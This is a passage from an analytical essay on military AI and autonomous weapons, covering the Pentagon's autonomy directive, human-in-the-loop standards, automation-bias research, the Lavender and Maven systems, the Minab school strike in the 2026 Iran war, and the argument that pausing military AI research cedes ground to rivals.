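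A service that calls its weapon semi-autonomous avoids the senior review, so it has a reason to prefer that label. For a drone whose software could select targets, the label depends on what the service intends. As a partial safeguard, the directive requires officials to document the decision to exempt a weapon, before development and again before fielding, but outsiders cannot check those documents. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment when asked about particular weapons, so nobody outside the government can say how often the reviewers have refused one.

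Besides cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, the directive exempts unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unexploded ordnance and mines from the procedure. (Mines have their own treaties, though the United States has not joined the one that bans anti-personnel mines.) The most important exemption for AI covers anything that is not a weapon system. A program that draws up a list of targets doesn't fire anything, so the senior review does not apply to it, no matter how much the people who do fire rely on its list.

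### Trump's order to revise the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster, removing "unnecessary barriers", and making sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

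The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", which describes a human on the loop. A new directive could fully satisfy the order without requiring anyone to select a target. However, the order does not direct the Pentagon to weaken the standard of human judgment, and it keeps commanders accountable at every level.

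A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work.

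Horowitz has a point, since no commander wants a weapon that might turn on friendly troops. But reliability is different from judgment. A drone that destroys every truck it is built to find is perfectly reliable, even though some of those trucks may be carrying refugees. Horowitz himself wanted Congress to put the human role in the use of force into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill tried to do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It did not define those levels, so it would have put the directive's vague phrase into law without clarifying it.

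The Pentagon had apparently published no new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. So the text of 25 January 2023 is still in force, as far as the public record shows. The Pentagon could have revised it without the public knowing, since it rewrote its targeting doctrine quietly in April and the president's memorandum provides for a classified annex. The law requires that Congress be told of a new directive within 30 days, but it does not require the committees to announce it.

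### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Most critics of the American standard prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British disarmament group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. The two standards differ mainly in timing. A commander can exercise judgment before an attack and then let the weapon operate on its own. Control suggests that someone can still intervene during the attack, or at least understands the weapon and the location well enough to predict what the weapon will do.

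The gap between them depends on what counts as one use of force. In the desert example, if each strike on a vehicle is a separate use, nobody controls it and the attack fails the test. If the whole hour is a single use, the commander decided on it with good information, and being able to recall the drones might be enough to pass. Supporters of meaningful human control do not all define a single use in the same way, and this has helped the phrase gain wide support.

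Governments can also adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" and stay close to the American position. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, quotes British doctrine as promising such control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which restores the flexibility that the first phrase seemed to remove. NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care, and to clear human responsibility.

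Campaigners want to strengthen the idea with outright bans. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joins Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in calling for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to Anews, the coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control.

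The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, relies less on the word "control". It wants to ban using autonomous weapons against people and restrict their targets to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Since 2021 it has also called for a ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, and for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale other autonomous weapons may operate.

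A rule about targets is clearer than a rule about judgment, because people can usually agree on whether a weapon's target profile describes a human being or a radar. There is also a good legal reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected from attack, and a sensor that detects body heat and movement may not distinguish that soldier from one who is still fighting. But the ban would also cover a sentry gun in an empty border zone, where the risk to civilians might be very small.

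The Pentagon makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. It exempts supervised defensive weapons from the senior review only when their targets are objects. American policy permits autonomous weapons that attack people, but they need the senior review.

Devitt (2023) proposed another rival in *Meaningful Human Command*, a paper on moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. The word "command" shifts attention from the operator at a screen to the commander who sets the objective and limits. That suits a swarm of a hundred drones, which no operator could control one by one. It also fits the way armies already assign responsibility, since a general answers for an attack without aiming the guns. However, a general relies on soldiers who can refuse an order or notice that a building is full of children. If autonomous weapons replace those soldiers, there may be nobody to do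 either. Meaningful human command would be hard to distinguish from appropriate human judgment unless it came with rules on what the commander must know beforehand and be able to stop afterwards.

### Why one loop may be too few

All these standards have to account for the many decisions that make up an attack. In the sequence soldiers call a kill chain, they find something, identify it, track it, choose a weapon, strike and assess the result. Software may do any of these jobs. An officer who gives the order to fire is in the loop for that decision, but a program may already have decided where to point the cameras, which of fifty vehicles counted as hostile and which battery was free to fire.

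*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the kill chain as a weapon system and changing the Pentagon's definition to match. This would close the gap that lets target-list software escape review. It would also make the review much harder, because a chain may link dozens of programs that different suppliers update at different times, and officials would have to decide whether a weather forecast or a map belongs to it. Reviewing any software that nominates or ranks targets, but not the chain's other software, would be a narrower change and bring most of the benefit.

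The loop labels have no agreed legal standing. Outlook India points out that the degree of control depends on how a system is designed, how a force deploys it, and whether an operator can intervene in time. The labels are still useful shorthand, as long as someone also asks who chose the target, what that person knew, and what could still change before impact.

### Five test cases

With a fire-and-forget missile, a pilot selects an enemy tank, launches the missile and turns away while it steers itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, so a human is in the loop, although the pilot may be unable to stop the missile after launch. Some types are launched before their seeker has found the target and search for it on arrival. The directive still counts these as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics meant to ensure that only the chosen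 target is within the seeker's view. If a bus drives into that view, the missile may home in on the bus instead. The classification is based on a person's choice at launch and on the assumption that the scene will not change.

The American Phalanx, an automatic ship-defence gun, uses radar to detect an incoming missile, aim and fire. In automatic mode it needs no order for each shot, but sailors can stop it, which puts them on the loop. Because it protects a crewed ship and shoots at objects, it fits an exemption from the senior review. The label "on the loop" doesn't show how much time the sailors have to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and a sailor would have to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the gun within that time.

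Such a mistake happened in February 1991, during the Gulf War, when the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri. Even so, the gun is among the easiest autonomous weapons to justify, because it covers a small area, its targets hardly resemble anything civilian, and the ship may be lost without it. It is acceptable mostly because of those limits on area and target. The supervisor contributes little once firing has begun, but can decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode.

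A **loitering munition** is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears. Depending on the model, a human can be in, on or out of the loop. If an operator watches the video and picks the target, a human is in the loop. Anduril says its Altius works this way. If the munition finds its own target but an operator can call it off, the human is on the loop. The human is out of the loop with the Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters by itself.

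These versions may differ only in a software setting. The directive sensibly requires the senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption covers it. "Out of the loop" can also understate the human's role. Whoever launches a Harpy has chosen the area, the moment and the type of target, and the air-defence radars it attacks are seldom civilian. A munition with the same freedom to hunt for pickup trucks would also be called "out of the loop", but it would be far more dangerous than a Harpy.

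In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between many drones and their pilots, often in the last moments of the attack. According to Mother Jones, many drones in that war carry AI that takes over for the final 500 metres. If the pilot had already marked a particular vehicle and the software only follows it, the drone is semi-autonomous and a human is in the loop. If the drone loses that vehicle and picks another, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

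The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after losing contact, they would not attack targets nobody had selected. The matching paragraph of the 2023 edition omits this requirement, but the definition of "semi-autonomous" leads to the same result.

A drone that stays on the marked vehicle is still a problem because the pilot can no longer cancel the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 18 seconds to fly 500 metres, long enough for the crew to climb out with their hands up. The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows how hard it can be to tell whether the operators or the software selected the target. The Russian operators may have selected the petrol station and left the software to choose where to hit it, or they may have only sent the drone to the area and left the software to select the target. The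 wreckage looks the same in both cases, so investigators would need to know what the operators saw and ordered.

**An officer approves a machine-made target list.** A program combines satellite images, intercepted calls and drone footage, and proposes forty buildings as targets. An officer approves thirty, and aircraft bomb them. Since a person selected every target, the bombs are at most semi-autonomous weapons and a human is in the loop. The program is a decision-support system, which the directive's review does not cover.

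The label is more misleading here than in the other four cases. The officer can reject a building on the list but will probably never consider one that the program left out, and may know only what the program displays about each building. Scale makes this worse. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target.

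Early in the same campaign, US forces struck a girls' school that their records reportedly listed as a military facility because the data were out of date. Public reports do not establish that an AI system proposed the target, and people worked from outdated target files long before AI. Either way, an approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on. An officer who approves such a target is in the loop by any definition in the directive, and so is one who approves all forty buildings without opening any of the files.

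## Whether the human in the loop makes the decision

An approval is a decision only if the person could have refused and had some way of knowing when to. It is hard to say what an officer has decided by approving forty buildings as targets without opening a file. The officer needs time to examine each target and information that did not come through the system that proposed it, because checking the same faulty record again would only repeat the error. The officer also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, so as to spend the available time on the doubtful cases. Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse, and one who expects a reprimand for holding up a strike has less authority than the rules suggest.

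An article on The Cove imagines an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends. Analysts the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and a lawyer on the radio has 30 seconds to advise. Even if such scores are accurate on average, about six in every hundred recommendations with this score are wrong, and the screen doesn't show whether this is one of them.

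The article suggests that the lawyer ask whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". That is the right question, but 30 seconds is only long enough to find out whether such verification exists. The article also reminds officers that they can refuse, and the authority to do so is the only thing this commander clearly has.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to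 their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure doesn't measure automation bias, because it makes sense to correct a wrong answer on good advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

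Among participants who had done badly in practice rounds, only about half the switches made by those who knew little about AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew the most. On average, what participants heard about the AI's reliability also had little effect. Describing it as having had "extensive testing and training" raised switching by less than two percentage points.

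The participants were not soldiers, and few were at the expert end of the scale. Only 25 of 9,016 fully answered both quiz questions about AI. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer with a machine-made target list sees the machine's answer first. The experiment may therefore understate the problem. It also suggests a simple safeguard, making reviewers record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation.

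In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported a starker result. Their participants judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases and did much worse than they had on their own.

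Neither experiment covers months of work with the same system. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that operators question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. They present no new data, but the argument is plausible, because a reviewer who finds the software right 99 times in 100 has reason to think that checking is a waste of time.

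### The Patriot crews and Stanislav Petrov

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly planes and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's computer classified the plane as a missile homing in on radar, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications equipment that would have shown them more of the air traffic. On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

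Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and an established habit of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to it. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado were free to hold fire, but they had little time and no good second source of information, and waiting might have killed them if the computer had been right.

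Petrov had better grounds for doubt. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He had minutes to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

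Petrov's case is evidence that the right human in the loop can prevent disaster, though people often cite it as proof that having a human there is enough. He was an engineer who understood the system's weaknesses, and he later said that his colleagues, who had trained as soldiers to obey orders, might have passed the alarm on. His superiors reprimanded him for leaving gaps in his log, which would not have encouraged other officers to act as he did. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would have retaliated if he had confirmed the attack.

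### Lavender

Much of what the public knows about Israel's Lavender system comes from one investigation, whose figures the army disputes. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike.

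According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The army said such systems are meant to aid human analysis, not replace it, and dismissed the published figures as "baseless in fact".

The system is known to exist, but the numbers are allegations. The army's description does not refute the main worry, because a database that cross-references sources can still give an officer a name that he or she has no time to question. The 20-second figure, even if true, does not establish how carefully the army chose its targets, because other analysts may have worked on a name beforehand. Records of who reviewed what, and for how long, could resolve both points, but outsiders cannot see them.

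### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

Project Maven began as image recognition for drone footage and has grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning program from the US firm Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in a single view, and can suggest which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. The Pentagon added Claude in late 2024, and commanders can now have the combined system list and rank targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The New York Times (2026) describes Claude's role more narrowly, as helping to identify points of interest without directly creating targets.

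A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an American army corps using Maven matched the output of the main targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time moving data between systems, but any of them might also have noticed a mistake.

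Little public data on accuracy exists. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), cites specialists who say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Such averages vary with the object, the weather and the software version. They also have little bearing on a fixed building that analysts entered in a database years ago.

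In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day had more than 1,000, or about one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had split 1,000 targets equally that day, each would have had 14.4 minutes per target.

In 14.4 minutes a team could compare an old satellite image with a recent one and search the internet for the site's name, but it could not watch the site to see who goes in and out. If a thorough check took two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, and 84 teams would have to work round the clock to finish in a day.

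The teams may have had longer, because reviewers may have examined many of the targets before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice for fixed sites. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. People then review each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Another 48 hours would give the ten teams 28.8 more minutes per target. However, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped to cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. The public does not know how many teams there were or what they had checked beforehand.

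Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helps his officers "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Both claims may be true, but the people with that authority may not have had the time or information to use it.

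### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission also determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

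The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American target database still listed it as a military site. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that by about 2017 builders had put up walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound, and that images from the following year showed a football field. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that had no link to the target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

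AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. But Klare reports that a preliminary assessment by Central Command found the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti thought the site more likely came from the list compiled over decades. Both could be right if Maven drew on the old list, but no public document confirms that it did.

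In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry spoke to journalists on condition of anonymity. They attributed the strike to gaps in the intelligence, an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to finalise targets, cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flawed intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

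No published inquiry has found that AI selected the school or caused the strike. The reporting supports only the claim that some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not make, and that this was one of several causes. If the officials are right, the reviewers had the authority to remove the school from the list, but they did not have the analyst's note and misjudged what the software would catch.

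Some of the other causes had nothing to do with AI. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme to map where civilians are and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the remaining civilian-harm teams had reviewed the Minab site. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional and it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Either check could have caught the error, whether or not Maven was used.

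The Pentagon's report could settle some of this. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in October advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December.

### How errors get past a reviewer

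A calculation with invented figures shows how many mistakes can survive a human check. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. The reviewers remove 30 of the 100 wrong targets and let 70 through. If they also approve every correct target, they will have approved 970 targets, about 7% of them wrong.

Better reviewers and better software would both help. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors, 40 wrong targets would pass. If the software made half as many errors and reviewers still caught 30%, 35 would pass. But reviewers who get used to better software may look less closely. If they caught only 10% of its 50 errors, 45 would pass, and most of the gain from halving the error rate would remain.

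A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different things. If each independently catches 30 of every 100 wrong targets, together they catch 51 and miss 49. If both rely on the same out-of-date database, the second may catch nothing the first missed. At Minab, more reviewers with the same seven-year-old satellite images would probably have approved the same building, but one reviewer with a current image might have caught the error.

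### The case that machines would make fewer mistakes

The analysts who left the school in the database were human, and defenders of military AI argue that machines could do better. In March 2018 the United States submitted a white paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, arguing that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Munitions could disarm themselves if they failed to find a target. Software could warn commanders about nearby civilians and help predict the effects of an attack, and automatic targeting could make weapons more accurate. An uncrewed vehicle could wait to identify an attacker, while soldiers might have to shoot back at once to survive.

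In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence and vice-chairman of a government commission on AI, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than humans do in battle, according to HotAir's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel*. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". Because the claim is still a hypothesis, it supports testing such a weapon but not yet fielding it.

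The Minab strike gives this side some support. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that a simple internet search could have prevented it. Software can compare every site on a list with recent images and public maps, and fatigue won't affect its nine-hundredth check as it might a person's. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

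Using AI to flag possible schools is much easier to defend than using it to propose targets. If a program mistakes a barracks for a school, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if a program proposes a school as a target because it mistook it for a barracks, the school may be attacked unless the reviewer catches the error. The same error rate may therefore be acceptable for flagging schools but not for proposing targets.

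Human intervention can also make matters worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely. Kahn thinks a human in the loop creates a false sense of security unless armed forces also train people and design systems to counter automation bias.

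She is right about the false security, but a catapult launch is a poor guide to targeting. Engineers know what a good launch looks like and can learn from every previous one, and nobody on the deck is trying to fool the computer. In war the enemy hides and uses decoys, and the attacker may not find out for months, if ever, whom a missile killed.

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The comparison works for error rates, but self-driving cars do not usually lead to many more journeys, while Maven lets armed forces strike many more targets. Suppose an older, slower process approved 200 targets, of which 20, or 10%, were wrong. The list of 970 in the earlier example has a lower error rate, about 7%, but it contains 70 wrong targets. More strikes might shorten a war and save lives overall, but that claim needs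 its own evidence.

Researchers could test the main claim by giving the same past cases, with known answers, to analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software at wartime speed. The cases should include decoys, outdated records and civilian buildings on former bases. Armed forces could also slip known mistakes into target lists during exercises and measure how many of them reviewers catch, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. The Pentagon has apparently published no such results for Maven.

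Evidence from real wars would have to include both the number of civilians killed per strike and the total killed, and some of it would have to come from people on the ground. Annett and Giordano warn of a feedback loop in which a military judges the effects of an attack with the same data systems that informed the attack. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the damage report may record a destroyed barracks.

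## The argument that halting research cedes ground to rivals

Armed forces might want AI even if it never made an attack more accurate, because their enemies may have it. That worry is behind the best-known argument for continuing military AI research, which says that a state that halts hands an advantage to rivals who would use it worse. The argument has five premises:

1. AI gives a large military advantage.
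2. Rivals will continue their research whatever we do.
3. A state that loses its lead cannot regain it in time.
4. Rivals with weaker human-rights records would use the advantage worse.
5. The harm that continuing prevents exceeds the risk that it adds.

"We" could be any state considering a halt, though most people who make the argument mean the United States and its allies.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If AI gave little advantage, a rival could have it alone without doing much harm. If rivals would stop when we did, nobody would gain ground. If a lost lead were easy to regain, a state could halt, watch its rivals and restart when one of them came close. If the rival would use AI no worse than we would, a halt might still hurt our interests, but the world would be no worse off. And if continuing adds more danger than it removes, a state should not continue even if the other four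 premises are true.

The argument is less certain than any one of its five premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. At 95% each, the chance is 77%. A government may reasonably take precautions against a danger that is less likely than not, but it then has to compare the drawbacks of those precautions with the size of the danger, and the fifth premise is about that comparison. If the argument fails, there may still be other reasons to continue, such as the hope of more precise weapons.

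### Who makes the argument

When an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI training in March 2023, many American officials replied by arguing for the first time that halting research would cede ground to rivals. Within days, General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, warned a House subcommittee about the effects of a pause, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Command Chief*. In May the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected the idea of "taking a knee for six months", as Colin Demarest reported for the trade publication C4ISRNET. "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community," Sherman said, although the letter had not asked either official to pause.

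The fullest exchange on this argument is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), the transcript of a 19 April hearing. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange, Fox News reported. He also doubted that democracies would know how to use one. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days" apart from the advantage given to the adversary. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology firm Shift5, expected adversaries to carry on during a pause and the United States to lose its leadership on ethics and norms.

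The witnesses worried about more than weapons. Sankar pointed out that China requires its generative models to display socialist characteristics, and feared that such models would become the world standard. The witnesses mostly discussed whether rivals would continue their research, and said little about how long the United States would need to catch up after a pause.

Later in the hearing, Matheny said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity. He feared new cyber and biological weapons, and thought the models behind them would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. A state that cannot protect its research may therefore help arm its rivals.

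Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in a New York Times essay in July 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause to debate the merits of military technology. In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023), a former under secretary of defence for policy, argued that stopping American progress on military AI would be both impossible and a mistake, because China could end up with armed forces that operated too fast for the United States to match.

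An official version of the argument came earlier, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade and that progress in AI brings "significant first-mover advantages". The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). But in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it also recommended asking Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and funding research on how to verify future limits.

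Amodei makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyber defences, and would have to reject AI-driven repression at home. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

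Amodei also thinks a lead would make caution possible. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. A country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. This argument supports having a lead, but it also implies that the leader should slow down at some point.

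These proponents are less independent of one another than they may seem. Matheny and Schmidt both served on NSCAI and co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which urged the United States to secure a "democratic advantage" in AI with its allies. Amodei thanked Matheny and Cuéllar for comments on his essay.

Several proponents also have a financial interest. Flournoy disclosed that she had advised Shield AI, which makes AI-piloted drones, and was advising Rhombus Power, whose software the military uses. Executives of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon sat on NSCAI, according to Times Free Press' *AI panel urges US boost tech skills*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they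 don't make the proponents' premises false.

### How large the advantage is

The best measurements come from Ukraine. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. Most of these drones had little or no AI, so their success is mainly evidence that cheap aircraft and skilled pilots are effective.

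In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that AI software which takes over navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15% hit rate, but only 1.3 at 75%. Even if the software doubled the price of a drone, the cost of a hit would fall by 60%.

This is a large advantage, but Bondar relied on people involved in Ukraine's drone effort rather than a controlled trial. Success rates also change as the enemy adapts. The software mainly solves the problem of jamming, which Russia also solved by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables that need no radio link. Ukraine soon copied it. The value of AI is therefore the difference in performance between an AI-guided drone and the best alternative, and that difference may be much smaller than the one between 15% and 75%.

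Neither side has won the war with AI. This does not refute the premise, because both sides have AI, and an army that faced jamming without AI guidance would be worse off. It does suggest that an army is at risk without AI-guided drones, but that having them first is not enough to win a war.

The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan showed what drones could do to an army with weak air defences, but it provides little evidence about autonomy. At the Senate hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that loitering munitions in that war had chosen their targets with no human in the loop, and all three witnesses agreed. However, Azerbaijan's best-known drone in the war, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, has a remote pilot. The country's Israeli Harop munitions can work with an operator who picks the target, and no public evidence shows that they attacked without one.

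The American campaign against Iran is a more recent example. AI clearly helped US forces strike targets quickly, but the United States already had far stronger air power than Iran, and a count of 13,000 targets cannot show how the war would have gone with a slower system.

In a DARPA contest in August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real pilot has. The result is good evidence that AI reacts and manoeuvres faster than a human, but weak evidence about air combat, where finding the enemy first usually matters more.

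Speed is the strongest reason to accept the premise. NSCAI argued that people could not defend against drone swarms, missile attacks or AI-enabled cyberattacks without machines. This has been true of missile defence for decades. It is much less clear that planning a month-long campaign faster gives as large an advantage.

Amodei's comparison with swordsmen concerns a kind of AI that does not yet exist. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with ten million of them working on military strategy and another ten million on drone manufacture. Such systems could give an enormous advantage, but results from Ukraine are not evidence either way.

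The largest military advantage from AI might come from using it throughout the economy rather than from military research. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI with industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by only 7%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land, largely because their economies could support much stronger armed forces. If AI works in the same way, a state that stopped research on autonomous weapons but used AI throughout its economy would keep much of the advantage, which a state that continued the research but neglected AI in its economy would lose.

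### What China and Russia have built

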